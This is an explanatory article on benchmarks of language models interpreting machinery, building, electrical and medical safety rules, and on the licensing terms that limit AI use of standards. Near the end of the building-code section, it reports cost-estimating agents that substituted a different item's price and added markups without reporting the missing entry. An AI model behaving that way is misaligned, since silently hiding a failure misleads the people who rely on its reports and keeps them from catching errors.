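Annex A of ISO 13849-1 contains a chart, called the risk graph, that leads from three questions to the required performance level. Each question has two possible answers:

- **Severity.** S1 is a slight injury that people normally recover from. S2 is a permanent injury or death.
- **Frequency.** F1 means that people are seldom or only briefly in danger. F2 means often or for a long time, and more than once every 15 minutes counts as often.
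- **Possibility of avoidance.** P1 means that a person could get out of the way under some conditions. P2 means that escape is scarcely possible.

| Severity | Frequency | Avoidance | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F1 | P1 | a |
| S1 | F1 | P2 | b |
| S1 | F2 | P1 | b |
| S1 | F2 | P2 | c |
| S2 | F1 | P1 | c |
| S2 | F1 | P2 | d |
| S2 | F2 | P1 | d |
| S2 | F2 | P2 | e |

A press that could crush a hand is rated S2. An operator who loads it by hand every minute is often in danger, so the frequency is F2. The safety function then needs level d if the press closes slowly enough for the operator to pull back, and level e if it doesn't. For a mechanic who reaches in once a month, the slow press needs level c and the fast one needs level d.

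The whole table comes down to a sum. Count S2, F2 and P2 as 1 and the milder answers as 0:

levels above a = 2 × severity + frequency + avoidance

A mistake about frequency or avoidance therefore moves the result by one level, and a mistake about severity moves it by two.

A rule this short is easy to copy, and makers of safety equipment such as Pilz and SICK have reprinted the graph in free guides. Most of the standard covers the harder task of designing a control system and calculating whether it reaches the required level, and free guides tend to summarise that part. Even a copy of the graph can leave out a condition. The 2015 edition let designers lower the result by one level if they could justify that the dangerous event was unlikely, but the eight rows don't include this option.

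### Six models and one chart

*Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (Iyenghar, 2025) tested whether language models can work out the required level from a written description of a hazard. Iyenghar works for innotec, a German safety consultancy, and had already built an open collection of 7,800 hazard scenarios. In one of them, a maintenance worker setting up a machine risks a slight burn from an electric arc. The worker seldom comes near the arc but could hardly avoid the burn, so the required level is b.

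The test used two sets of 100 scenarios. The first set described severity, frequency and avoidance in nearly the same words as the standard, so a model needed little more than the chart to answer. A safety engineer wrote the second set in workshop language, with phrases such as "hands inside a nip area during setup", so the model also had to decide which category each phrase belonged to.

The six models were Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini and o4-mini. All date from 2025, and today's best models are much stronger. Each model answered every scenario five times with each of six prompts. One prompt contained only the scenario. The others added some combination of the rules from Annex A, instructions to reason through the three questions step by step, and similar hazards from a database.

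On the first set, every model got at least 92 percent right when the prompt contained the rules, and many got about 99 percent. When the prompt contained only the scenario, o3-mini got 45 percent right. When the prompt contained step-by-step instructions but no rules, GPT-5 mini scored 99 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40 percent.

GPT-5 mini had almost certainly learned the chart in training and could have done so from any of the free copies, so the price of ISO 13849-1 did no visible harm here. Claude's low score is harder to explain. Claude may have failed to recall the chart, or the instructions may have lowered its score, since it did worse than o3-mini did without instructions. Either explanation could be true even if the commentary on the standard is accurate, and the benchmark didn't test whether free guides contain the same mistakes.

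The second set was harder. Without the rules, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and several models scored between 55 and 60 percent when given only the scenario. With the rules added, every model scored at or near its best, and Claude and DeepSeek scored around 95 percent.

Without the rules, the models erred towards levels a and b, and on the first set they missed some hazards that needed level e. A designer who trusted such an answer would build a control system that fails too often. With the rules in the prompt, all six models found every level-e hazard in the first set.

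The gain from adding the rules is less impressive than it looks, because Iyenghar's program generated the correct answers from the same chart. For the first set, a prompt that includes the rules practically contains the answers. The high scores show that models can apply an eight-row table, which is a much smaller task than finding and applying the right clause in a long standard.

### When retrieved examples mislead

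Two of the six prompts included up to three similar hazards, which a search program retrieved from a database of about 1,020. The program did not retrieve any text from ISO 13849-1. On the engineer's scenarios, Claude scored 99 percent and o4-mini scored 97 percent with the rules and retrieved examples. But DeepSeek scored only 72 percent, compared with about 95 percent with the rules alone, and o3-mini scored 70 percent.

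The figures for DeepSeek don't quite fit together. Iyenghar also reports a score of 92 percent for DeepSeek, apparently with the same retrieved examples plus step-by-step reasoning. To get from 72 to 92 on 100 scenarios, the reasoning would have had to correct at least 20 wrong answers. Yet the article's list of changed answers for DeepSeek contains three that the reasoning spoiled and none that it corrected:

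72 + 0 − 3 = 69

Retrieval may well have hurt DeepSeek, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The article's individual cases are more informative because they show how a retrieved example can cause a model to answer wrongly. In one scenario, vibrating equipment causes temporary joint pain. The exposure is frequent, but the worker can avoid the harm, for instance by taking breaks, so the correct answer is b. The search program returned examples of hazards that it described as "scarcely possible" to avoid. GPT-5 mini still answered b when it had the rules and these examples. When the prompt also told it to reason step by step, it treated the joint pain as equally hard to avoid and answered c. Three other models raised a scenario about splashing liquid metal from d to e in much the same way. Answers that are too high make a machine more expensive rather than more dangerous.

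Step-by-step reasoning on top of the examples helped o3-mini but hurt Claude. It corrected six of o3-mini's answers and spoiled one, while it corrected one of Claude's and spoiled eight. Some of the corrections were partly luck. In a scenario about noise, o3-mini chose S2, F1 and P1 and answered d, which matched the answer key, although those three ratings lead to c.

Several models also rated avoidance as P2 because workers might not wear their protective equipment. Iyenghar explains that this reason isn't valid under ISO 13849-1. Avoidance depends on the task itself, such as how fast the machine moves and how much warning people get. This is one of the conditions that the eight rows leave out. A tool that fetched the official paragraph on avoidance might have prevented the mistake, but the benchmark had no such tool. The benchmark therefore shows that badly matched examples can mislead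 a model, but not how much the official text would help.

### ChatGPT with an expert beside it

The risk graph is only one step in making a machine safe. *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) tested ChatGPT on more of the process, using ISO 12100 for motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and rotary printing presses. ChatGPT listed the hazards and suggested required performance levels. A safety expert then reviewed its answers and sent back corrections for another attempt.

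After this feedback, ChatGPT's answers fully matched the existing assessments in all four cases. It also suggested some hazards and unusual situations that added to the analysis. The average ratings were 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.95 for time saved.

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The title refers to a general weakness of language models, but it also fits the experiment. An expert who knows the right answer can keep correcting a chatbot until it agrees. ChatGPT's full agreement at the end shows that it can take corrections, but is poor evidence that it knew ISO 12100 beforehand.

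The four cases also appear to be worked examples from a free guide to ISO 13849 by Germany's statutory accident insurers. If so, ChatGPT's training data may have included the answers. A new kind of machine would have no published assessment to check against, so the expert would have to notice a missing hazard unaided.

### Standards that anyone can download

If access barriers explain why models make mistakes about machinery standards, models should do better on equally technical documents that are free. One possible comparison is the specifications for mobile phone networks, which the international 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes and posts online for anyone to download.

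TeleQnA, a 2023 collection of 10,000 multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, included questions on such specifications. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well on general questions about the field but struggled with complex ones about standards, and they improved when the prompt included relevant text. Both models are long out of date, so these results don't show what current models can do. The pattern is the same as with the risk graph, but here a paywall could not have caused it. Detailed technical rules may be hard for models to recall even when they are free to read.

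ISO also sells the standard for the C++ programming language, but the committee that writes it posts working drafts for free, and the last draft before publication is very close to the final text. A crawler can therefore collect nearly all the rules of C++ without anyone buying the standard.

Good answers about C++ still wouldn't show that the free drafts were the reason, because a model may have learned the answers from the enormous amount of C++ code and discussion that programmers have published. Most public code is also older than the latest edition of the standard, so a model that has read the current rules may still write in the older style. As in the earlier guard rail example, the official text is available, but other material outnumbers it.

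A fair comparison would need free and sold standards that are otherwise alike. Europe has some promising pairs, because ETSI and CENELEC both write standards for radio equipment under the same EU law, but ETSI gives its standards away while national bodies sell CENELEC's. Researchers could choose documents of similar length and age, measure how much free commentary each one has, and ask language models the same kinds of questions about both.

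### What buyers may do with AI

Iyenghar's most reliable method was to put the rules in the prompt. ISO requires a separate AI licence for an engineer to do this with the risk graph from a purchased copy of ISO 13849-1. Buyers also need an extra licence to build a standard's content into ordinary software, including "rules engines" and compliance systems, so even a simple calculator based on the eight rows might require one. ISO can audit a buyer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

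Copyright generally protects the wording of a standard and the drawing of a chart, but not the method behind them. Someone who takes only the method from a free guide therefore has more freedom than a buyer, who has to accept ISO's terms.

This gives some unexpected support to the fifth link of the paywall hypothesis, because even an engineer who owns the official text may find it legally simpler to give a chatbot the commentary. However, these terms are not evidence of how many engineers obey them.

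The IEC's rules are at least as strict. Its *Terms & conditions*, last updated in August 2025, prohibit buyers from putting its publications into any AI tool, public or privately licensed, without express permission, so a company needs permission even to use them in its own chatbot. Read literally, the same clause prohibits using an IEC standard to develop any "software program", although one part of IEC 61508 sets requirements for safety software. The IEC almost certainly doesn't intend this, but a cautious lawyer might still want written confirmation.

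National sellers set their own terms. In the United States, ANSI's *End User License Agreement* prohibits both training and prompting. A clause in the agreement also replaces the buyer's rights under copyright law, including fair use, with the agreement's own terms. If courts enforce that clause, a buyer couldn't rely on the reasoning in *UpCodes* to defend a use that the agreement forbids. PECB, which resells standards, also bans AI use and explains that its own supply terms require the ban, so buying from a reseller does not avoid the restriction.

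The British seller, BSI, uses much older wording. Its terms for single purchases forbid customers to store any part of a standard "in a retrieval system" without written permission, except where copyright law allows it. Book publishers used that phrase long before chatbots existed, but it closely describes a company loading a standard into a search tool for a language model. BSI does offer tailored licences for putting standards content into software products.

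Germany has gone furthest towards a regular AI licence. DIN Media sells the standards of DIN, the German standards body. Before the licence existed, DIN Media told customers on a help page that they could not use standards in AI, and promised a licence from the end of 2025. Its *Updated General Terms and Conditions (GTC)*, in force since 24 June 2026, require customers to buy an AI licence before they let software analyse, index or extract content from a standard.

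According to DIN Media's *AI licenses for standards*, a customer must be a member of DIN, have bought or subscribed to the documents, and hold the right to reproduce them internally. The licence covers use in closed, internal AI systems until it expires. DIN Media can supply the text as XML, which marks up a document's structure for software and should make it easier to retrieve a clause together with its heading and notes. The customer has to build the system and remains responsible for decisions based on its output.

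DIN Media advertises the licence with a version of the paywall hypothesis: "Use the original standard text instead of uncertain public sources." It has an interest in that argument and offers no test results to support it. The advice is sensible for an engineer who needs an exact clause, but the benchmark suggests that using the original text matters less for content as widely copied as the risk graph.

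The German licence may not help much with the three machinery standards either. It currently covers DIN standards except those of VDE, the German electrical engineering association. The German edition of IEC 61508 carries a VDE number. It is unclear whether the licence includes German editions of ISO standards, such as DIN EN ISO 13849-1. DIN Media says only that ISO "may follow".

ISO and the IEC are less restrictive about AI in their own work. In June 2026 they issued new guidance for the committees that write standards, according to ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026). It sets out acceptable uses for individual tools and for tools licensed by ISO, the IEC or their national members. ISO also has an AI assistant, ISO Companion, which answers from sources including the text of ISO/IEC 17000, a standard on the vocabulary of conformity assessment. An engineer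 who wants a similar tool for ISO 13849-1 has to negotiate a licence first.

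## Fire, building and electrical codes: recall and retrieval

Hong Kong's Buildings Department publishes the city's fire safety code as a free download, so a paywall can't explain the mistakes language models make about it. In tests on that code and on free American documents, models made many errors, but much of the error disappeared once they had the right text. Finding that text is difficult because codes are full of tables, exceptions and local changes that search programs handle badly.

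### A free fire code in Hong Kong

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, tested 12 language models on Hong Kong's Code of Practice for Fire Safety in Buildings 2011. They used 400 multiple-choice questions and 100 open-ended ones, modelled on the local professional exam for architects. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and the researchers kept only those that both expert reviewers thought valid.

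One open-ended question is about a restaurant for about 80 people whose glass front door swings inwards to keep the pavement clear. The reference answer is that the code doesn't allow this. A door that serves more than 30 people has to open in the direction of escape, because a crowd pushing towards an inward-opening door can trap itself.

The prompts named the code but contained none of its text, so the models had to answer mostly from memory. The commercial models got about 80 to 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. Grok-4 scored highest, but it could also search the web, which may have helped it. Even a small open model from DeepSeek got 66 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Many of the questions probably need more common sense than knowledge of the code. One is whether an office may send people through a locked storeroom containing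 solvents to reach the exit stairs.

Architects and fire engineers then rated open-ended answers from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3, without knowing which model had written which answer. The average accuracy ratings ranged from 57 to 66 percent. Raters chose a description for each answer, and each description carried a fixed score:

| What the rater found | Score, % |
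|---|---|
| Fully accurate | 100 |
| Small inaccuracy or omission | 90 |
| Real clause cited, but an irrelevant one | 80 |
| Critical information left out | 60 |
| Invented content | 30 |
| Rule fundamentally misunderstood | 0 |

A model would therefore average 60 percent if it left something critical out of every answer, or if it answered three questions in five perfectly and completely misunderstood the other two. Qiu and colleagues report that most answers had a major problem, meaning one of the bottom four rows, but they don't say how many fell into each row. Those counts would help test the paywall hypothesis, since a model that had learned the code from summaries should mostly leave things out.

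The ratings are also rough. The researchers excluded 32 of the 100 questions because the experts disagreed so much on them, and agreement on the rest was only moderate. Even the Buildings Department may interpret a provision in more than one way. Some raters marked more harshly because they knew an AI had written the answers. GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen model scored almost the same, at 57.6 and 57.4 percent, although GPT-4.1 had done better on the multiple-choice questions.

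These models are older than today's best, which would probably score higher. They also may not have trained on the code, because it is a long PDF and Common Crawl cut off large files for years. But the results do show that chatbots can explain a safety code badly even when a government publishes it for free.

### Numbers in tables

Models are especially poor at recalling requirements that a code sets out in tables. *AECBench* (Liang, Huang et al., 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 4,800 questions in Chinese about architecture, engineering and construction. The models averaged 69 percent on multiple-choice questions about rules written in ordinary sentences, but 45 percent on those about rules in tables.

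One question asks how thick the concrete over the steel bars in a beam must be. This layer, called the cover, protects the steel from rust. For a beam in environmental category IIb, the table in the Chinese code gives 35 mm. A note underneath adds 5 mm if the concrete is grade C25 or weaker, as it is in the question:

required cover = 35 + 5 = 40 mm

In the example, the model gave 30 mm without the text and 40 mm with the table entry and the note in the prompt. A summary that included the table but not the note would make the value for the beam 5 mm too low.

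Liang and colleagues repeated the table questions with two kinds of help. In one version, an expert wrote out the relevant part of the table in words. In the other, GPT-4.1 converted a picture of the table into HTML, the format of web pages. The averages were:

| What the model received | Questions about a table's content, % correct | Design decisions based on a table, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 41 |
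| Expert's description in words | 99 | 87 |
| Automatic conversion to HTML | 73 | 68 |

The models could therefore apply the rules well once they had them in a usable form. But the expert had made the task much easier by finding the right table and spelling out what it required. The automatic conversion kept only about half the improvement, mainly because it made mistakes in complex tables, such as those with cells that span several rows or columns.

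A model may also recall a fact when asked directly but get it wrong in a longer piece of work. In an example from AECBench, a model was asked for the seismic intensity of a district of Wuhan, which determines how earthquake-resistant a building there must be, and correctly answered 6 degrees. When the same model wrote a design report for a building in that district, it used 7. This is only one case, but something similar may help explain why the models in Hong Kong did so much better on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones.

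AECBench didn't compare free codes with sold ones, so it can't show whether a paywall made the tables harder to recall. It does suggest that a model might learn little from a free code's tables even if a crawler collected the entire code.

### Free American documents, with and without the text

Samsami and Sayed (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards*, more carefully separated recall from reading. They wrote 70 questions on seven free documents that construction inspectors use, from the federal workplace-safety regulator (OSHA), the Federal Highway Administration and Connecticut's transport department. Three inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered every question from memory and again when given five retrieved passages. For all but the longest document, the models also answered when given the complete text.

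Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 1 to 5. As a check, a licensed engineer rated 75 of them without knowing which model had written them, and 83 percent of the engineer's ratings were within one point of Claude's.

When the models answered from memory, between 56 and 64 percent of each model's answers were factually unacceptable. When they were given retrieved passages, the figure fell to 7 percent for Claude, 10 percent for GPT-4o mini and 19 percent for Gemini. All seven documents are free, so paywalls did not cause the errors the models made from memory.

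But the figures from memory understate how well the models did. One question asks for the engineer named on "the second drawing", which nobody could answer without the drawings. The scoring also gave a model low marks for answering that it didn't know. Samsami and Sayed write that the models rarely declined to answer, yet eight of the nine responses from memory that they print give no definite answer. The ninth contains a dangerous kind of error. Claude Haiku confidently gave a diameter of 5/8 inch for the cable that workers clip themselves to, while the project's drawings specify 3/8 inch.

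Scores from memory were highest for OSHA's quiz on fall protection (3.8 out of 5) and its digest of construction rules (3.5), and lowest for Connecticut's manual on testing materials (1.8) and the drawings for a single bridge (1.7). People have copied and discussed OSHA's rules all over the web, but few have written about the testing manual. This fits the evidence from NanoKnow that recall depends on how often a fact appears. Models may therefore recall a free document that nobody discusses as poorly as a paid one.

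Retrieval raised the average score for every document and helped most where scores from memory were lowest. The correlation between the score from memory and the improvement was −0.83, partly because a document that starts at 1.7 has more room to improve than one that starts at 3.8.

Supplying the complete document worked slightly better than retrieval, by 0.11 to 0.17 points, but took about 35 times as much text. The 247-page testing manual was too long to include. Retrieval scored only 3.3 on that manual, its lowest score, even though the program searched only the document the question came from and so could never return the wrong document or an outdated edition.

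### What rewriting does to a rule

The third link of the paywall hypothesis is that commentary departs from the official text. Ghosh and Mittal (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering*, measured how this can happen when language models do the rewriting. An AI agent (a model with its own task and tools) answered 30 questions about the National Electrical Code, the NFPA's rules for safe wiring, using text it retrieved from the code. Other agents then rewrote each answer in sequence, each for its own specialty, using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

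Essential information began to disappear after the second or third rewrite. After the fifth, the text was usually off topic.

Small losses add up quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that each rewrite keeps 90 percent of a rule's conditions. After five rewrites, the share left is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Five fairly careful writers would together lose about 41 percent of the conditions. For the concrete beam, losing one note changes 40 mm to 35 mm.

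The experiment is direct evidence that repeated restatement can ruin a rule, but it probably distorts rules more than ordinary commentary does. Each agent adapted the previous agent's version to a new purpose, while someone writing a guide for electricians can go back to the code. A language model also scored each version, checking for the code's own wording, exact limits and statements that a reader could trace to a section, so an accurate paraphrase may have lost marks.

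Some commentary passes through a similar chain. A blogger may paraphrase a course note that paraphrases a handbook, then ask a chatbot to shorten the result. Ghosh and Mittal suggest dividing each message into a part that agents must pass on unchanged and a part they may reword. They give no scores for this design, but for a safety rule it means quoting the clause, which is sensible even without scores.

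### Assistants that hold the code

Several organisations now sell or test assistants that retrieve building codes. UpCodes, which ASTM sued, offers one called Copilot that searches UpCodes' library of adopted codes and the standards they cite. UpCodes relies on fair use instead of a licence for the ten ASTM standards in the lawsuit, though the April ruling didn't cover Copilot.

UpCodes (2025) published its own test in *UpCodes Copilot vs. Generic AI Models*. It put 43 questions to Copilot, ChatGPT-5, Gemini and Microsoft's assistant, which is also called Copilot. An expert gave 1 point for a correct and complete answer, half a point for a partly correct one and nothing for a wrong one. After weighting by type of code, UpCodes Copilot scored 93 percent, on average 57 percentage points above the other three:

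average of the other three = 93 − 57 = 36 percent

A difference this large is unlikely to be luck, but the test has serious weaknesses. The company had an interest in the result, and the expert knew which tool had written each answer. Several categories had only two questions, and the report lists ten categories but gives results for twelve. It's unclear whether the rival chatbots could search the web. If they could, their poor scores would suggest that ordinary search often misses the right text. Otherwise, the test mainly compared reading with recall, and Copilot's advantage is much less surprising.

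The International Code Council has its own assistant, AI Navigator, and needs no outside licence to use its model codes because it holds the copyright. Navigator covers these codes and the versions that American states have adopted. The user picks a location and a year, and the search program finds matching sections. The language model then receives a long hidden prompt with instructions to cite the code, avoid guessing and distinguish commercial buildings from homes.

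According to the International Code Council's figures in *AI and Its Impact on the Building Industry* (Cilurso, 2025), ChatGPT 3.5 got fewer than 30 percent of core answers right and did even worse at citing sources, while Navigator was over 85 percent accurate at launch. Cilurso, who manages the Council's digital products, doesn't say how many questions the staff asked or how they marked the answers. The comparison is also old. Visitors to the Council's October 2023 conference could already play "Stump the Bot" with Navigator (*How the Code Council Is Accelerating Building Safety Innovation with Digital Solutions*), and general chatbots have improved greatly since then.

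An example in Cilurso's slides shows both the benefit of retrieval and a remaining problem. Asked whether a home heating system must be able to reach a minimum temperature, a general chatbot suggested around 68°F and advised the user to ask the local authorities. Navigator gave 68°F as the requirement and cited sections of two codes, one for houses and one for property maintenance. It added that 65°F is enough where the average monthly temperature is above 30°F, but didn't say which code contains this exception. A builder would have to open both to find out whether it applies to a new house.

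At the time, the Council was also planning to add its own commentary and expert answers to Navigator. This could make Navigator's answers easier to understand, but Navigator would have to keep the added material separate from the code, since the Council describes its commentary as advisory only.

The Council's terms bar outsiders from using its codes with AI, but it does share them with a chosen partner, Archistar. Archistar's software checks building plans against parts of the International Building Code. Their pilot included Los Angeles, Seattle and Houston.

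### One bank and four answers

The US Department of Energy has supported work on AI for energy codes at its Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. *Exploring Gen-AI applications in building research and industry* (2024) describes an early chatbot that used GPT-4 to search the International Energy Conservation Code and ASHRAE 90.1, an energy standard from an American society of heating and cooling engineers.

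Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, show how unreliable this kind of search can be. They asked how many watts of lighting the 2022 edition of ASHRAE 90.1 allows in a bank of 500 square metres, or about 5,382 square feet. The correct answer was 3,019 watts:

3,019 ÷ 5,382 ≈ 0.56 watts per square foot

Different models that could search the standard answered 5,500, 7,585, 5,400 and 3,019 watts. Only 3,019 is correct, and the other answers would let the bank install 1.8 to 2.5 times as much lighting as the standard allows.

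The answers depended on which table the model used. One table sets the limit for an actual design, while another, in Appendix G, is part of a method for rating a building's overall energy performance. GPT-4 and GPT-5 often used the Appendix G figures. Wan and colleagues suspect this is because more online examples discuss performance ratings.

If they are right, free material led the models to the wrong number even though the models could search the official text. That would support the paywall hypothesis and show that retrieval doesn't fully solve the problem. But this is a guess based on one question, and the search program may have fetched the wrong table.

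Wan and colleagues got the right answer consistently by connecting the model to COMcheck, the energy department's software for checking buildings against energy codes. COMcheck contains the requirements of ASHRAE 90.1, the International Energy Conservation Code and various state codes as programmed rules. The model only has to work out the building's type and size and the edition of the code. COMcheck then applies the rules, so the model doesn't have to interpret the standard's text. However, COMcheck can't answer questions about rules that haven't been programmed into it.

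Converting units can cause an error when the metric and American versions of a standard don't match exactly. In ASHRAE 90.1, a limit of 25,000 square feet in the American version is 2,300 square metres in the metric one, although an exact conversion gives about 2,323. A building of 2,310 square metres is therefore over the metric limit but under the American one.

### What search programs still miss

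Tables remain a problem even when the search program finds the right page. In *Table Comprehension in Building Codes using Vision Language Models and Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning*, Aqib, Hamza and colleagues (2025) gave five small open models 100 questions about tables in Canada's national building code. With an image of the right page, the models got 19 to 42 percent right. When GPT-4.1 first converted the tables into LaTeX, a text format for typesetting, they got 8 to 39 percent right.

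For one question, the models had to find how much hot water a house should be assumed to use at 11 a.m. The table gives 11.9 litres per hour, but two models answered 23.7, the figure for 10 a.m. in the next column. Training the models on 400 more table questions helped, raising one model's score from 20 to 41 percent. Today's leading models are far larger and should read tables better, but a 2024 Department of Energy poster listed reliable extraction from tables and figures as a long-term goal for its own assistant.

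Finding the right passage is difficult because codes repeat the same words. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering*, Aqib, Hamza and colleagues (2025) compared six search methods on the Canadian code. Elasticsearch, a program that matches words, did better than methods that compare meanings. However, they scored each method by how closely the text it found resembled the right passage, so a neighbouring clause with nearly the same wording could score well and still contain the wrong rule.

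Search programs that match words give more weight to rare ones. In a simple version, the weight of a word is:

weight = log(N ÷ (n + 1))

N is the number of passages in the code and n is the number that contain the word. If 400 of a code's 1,000 passages contain "door" and 4 contain "pivot", "door" gets a weight of 0.9 and "pivot" gets 5.3, using natural logarithms. For the restaurant in Hong Kong, whose front door is a glass pivot door, the program would favour passages about pivots. But the rule that decides the case depends on the number of people inside and may not mention pivots.

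Retrieval can also fail when the request and the database use different names. Ghosh and Mittal built another group of agents to estimate the cost of an electrical substation. The request named circuit breakers from MEPPI, but the price database listed them under Mitsubishi, so the agents couldn't find them. The agents took the price of a different option and added 5 percent to procurement and 2.5 percent to engineering, without reporting the missing entry. A person noticed when reading the logs. If agents failed the same way when looking up a code, they could invent a requirement that looks as official as a real one.

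A retrieved passage can also be accurate but incomplete if it leaves out exceptions or cross-referenced sections. Cilurso gives the example of a charcoal grill on the wooden balcony of a two-family house. The International Fire Code allows it only because of an exception for one- and two-family homes. A tool that retrieved only the general rule would wrongly indicate that the grill was forbidden. If the exception referred to another section, the tool would have to retrieve that too.

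The tool also has to know where the building is. Qiu and colleagues repeated the Hong Kong multiple-choice questions without naming the city. Grok-4's score fell from 90 to about 84 percent and Claude's from 86 to 81, while most other models lost a few points or less. The extra errors came from missing information about the location, which a free code alone wouldn't supply.

Rules for the same place can also conflict. While checking a question for AECBench, an expert noticed that a Chinese law on earthquake safety counts universities as schools, but a building standard doesn't. This classification determined how strict the design requirements for a university building were, so the researchers changed the question to ask about a primary school. A retrieval tool that found only one of these documents would give a confident answer without revealing the conflict.

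Local adoption is also easy to overlook. In a demonstration, the energy department's assistant looked up insulation requirements for Washington State in the 2019 edition of ASHRAE 90.1. The result would match state law only if the state had adopted that edition without changing the relevant part. UpCodes and AI Navigator reduce this risk by asking for the location first, but they still depend on staff to track every adoption and amendment.

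The user also has to provide the right facts. The International Code Council advises people to describe the building as specifically as possible, for example by asking about sprinklers in a newly built school. That works for an architect who knows which details matter, but a restaurant owner who asks whether the front door may open inwards may not think to mention that the room holds 80 people.

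## Neurology guidelines: open-web search against official sources

Tests on building codes show that retrieval often fails, but they don't show whether free commentary causes the failures. A group of neurologists in Düsseldorf came closer to testing this. They asked three search-based language models the same medical questions, both with the whole web to search and with only official sites. All three models did better with the official sites, and the weakest improved most. But the official pages seem to have been free to read, so a paywall can't explain the difference.

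### Models with and without the guideline

Doctors had already run a small test of whether a model gives better advice when it is given the relevant guideline. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM-Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) used the World Health Organization's guidelines on chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. Within a week of the new version's release on 29 March 2024, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 five invented cases in which the new advice differed from the old. One patient had raised liver enzymes and 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. Only the new guidelines recommend treating this patient, because they lowered the threshold for such patients from the 20,000 units set in 2015 to 2,000.

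Seven doctors judged whether GPT-4's answers to five cases agreed with the new guidelines. They accepted its answers from memory in 18 of 35 judgments (51 percent) and its answers with the guidelines attached in 32 of 35 (91 percent). The 51 percent is surprisingly high, because Siepmann and colleagues also report that GPT-4, when answering from memory, mostly followed the 2015 advice, which should have been wrong in every case. Some raters may have accepted vague answers, and agreement among the raters was only fair.

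The World Health Organization gives its guidelines away, so no paywall was involved. GPT-4 had simply finished training before the new version existed.

The Düsseldorf group's first study was much larger. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, took 13 recent guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology, the professional society of American neurologists. They picked five practical points from each guideline and wrote two questions on each point, one factual and one about an invented patient:

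13 × 5 × 2 = 130 questions

Each model answered every question four times. Neurologists then rated the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong, without knowing which model had given them. "Wrong" included advice that could harm a patient.

GPT-4o did best of the seven models that answered from memory, with 60 percent correct. When it could search the 13 guidelines, it got 87 percent. A model from Perplexity that searched the open web got 67 percent, which was not significantly better than GPT-4o's score from memory. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sources, because the models were different and GPT-4o searched only the documents behind the questions.

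The errors had several causes, and only one error clearly came from a bad source. In that case, a model with retrieval repeated an outdated dosage threshold from a document it had found. A model answering from memory gave 32°C as the temperature requirement for diagnosing brain death, when the guideline requires 36°C. A third answer drew on the official text of the right guideline but left out that the recommended treatment was off-label, meaning regulators hadn't approved the drug for that use.

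Masanneck and colleagues suggested limiting the web search to authoritative sites, a method called whitelisting.

### The restricted search

The group tested the idea on 18 March 2025 and published the results that October. Masanneck, in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, describes how they put the same 130 questions to three Perplexity models, called Sonar, Sonar-Pro and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. Each model answered every question four times with the open web and four times with only aan.com and neurology.org, the sites of the academy and its journals. The group also asked OpenEvidence, a search assistant for clinicians that draws only on biomedical literature. That made seven set-ups:

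130 × 4 × 7 = 3,640 answers

Two neurologists rated all the answers without knowing which set-up had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

| Model | Open web, % correct | Official sites only, % correct | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4 | 78.1 | 17.7 |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8 | 87.7 | 7.9 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2 | 89.0 | 7.9 |

OpenEvidence got 82.5 percent.

For Sonar, the restriction also cut the number of wrong answers by about a third, from 61 out of 520. For the two stronger models, the number of wrong answers hardly changed. The average ratings confirm this. A correct answer scored 2, an inaccurate one 1 and a wrong one 0. Each of the stronger models gave 41 more correct answers with the official sites. If all 41 had moved up one step, from inaccurate to correct, the average would have risen by:

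41 ÷ 520 ≈ 0.08

Masanneck reports this increase for both models. The restriction therefore mostly turned nearly right answers into right ones and left the worst errors in place, which matters if the purpose is safety. The gain for Sonar-Pro is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16.

Drawing on more material from the open web, commentary included, seems to have improved answers about as much as restricting the search to official sites. Sonar and Sonar-Pro used the same underlying language model, Meta's Llama 3.3, but Sonar-Pro could take in more text from more sources. On the open web, Sonar-Pro gave 101 more correct answers than Sonar. Restricting Sonar to the official sites added 92. Perplexity may have changed other things between the two products, but the comparison suggests that Sonar's errors came partly from taking in too little text.

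### Sources and odds

The group also checked which sources each answer cited. One researcher labelled journals, official guidelines and the pages of professional societies as professional, and news sites, blogs and general health portals as non-professional. The group then calculated odds ratios to see whether answers that cited certain sources got better ratings.

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 60 percent of answers are correct, the odds of a correct answer are 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves the odds to 0.75, or about 43 percent correct, so the percentage falls by less than half. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the original odds to 3, or 75 percent correct.

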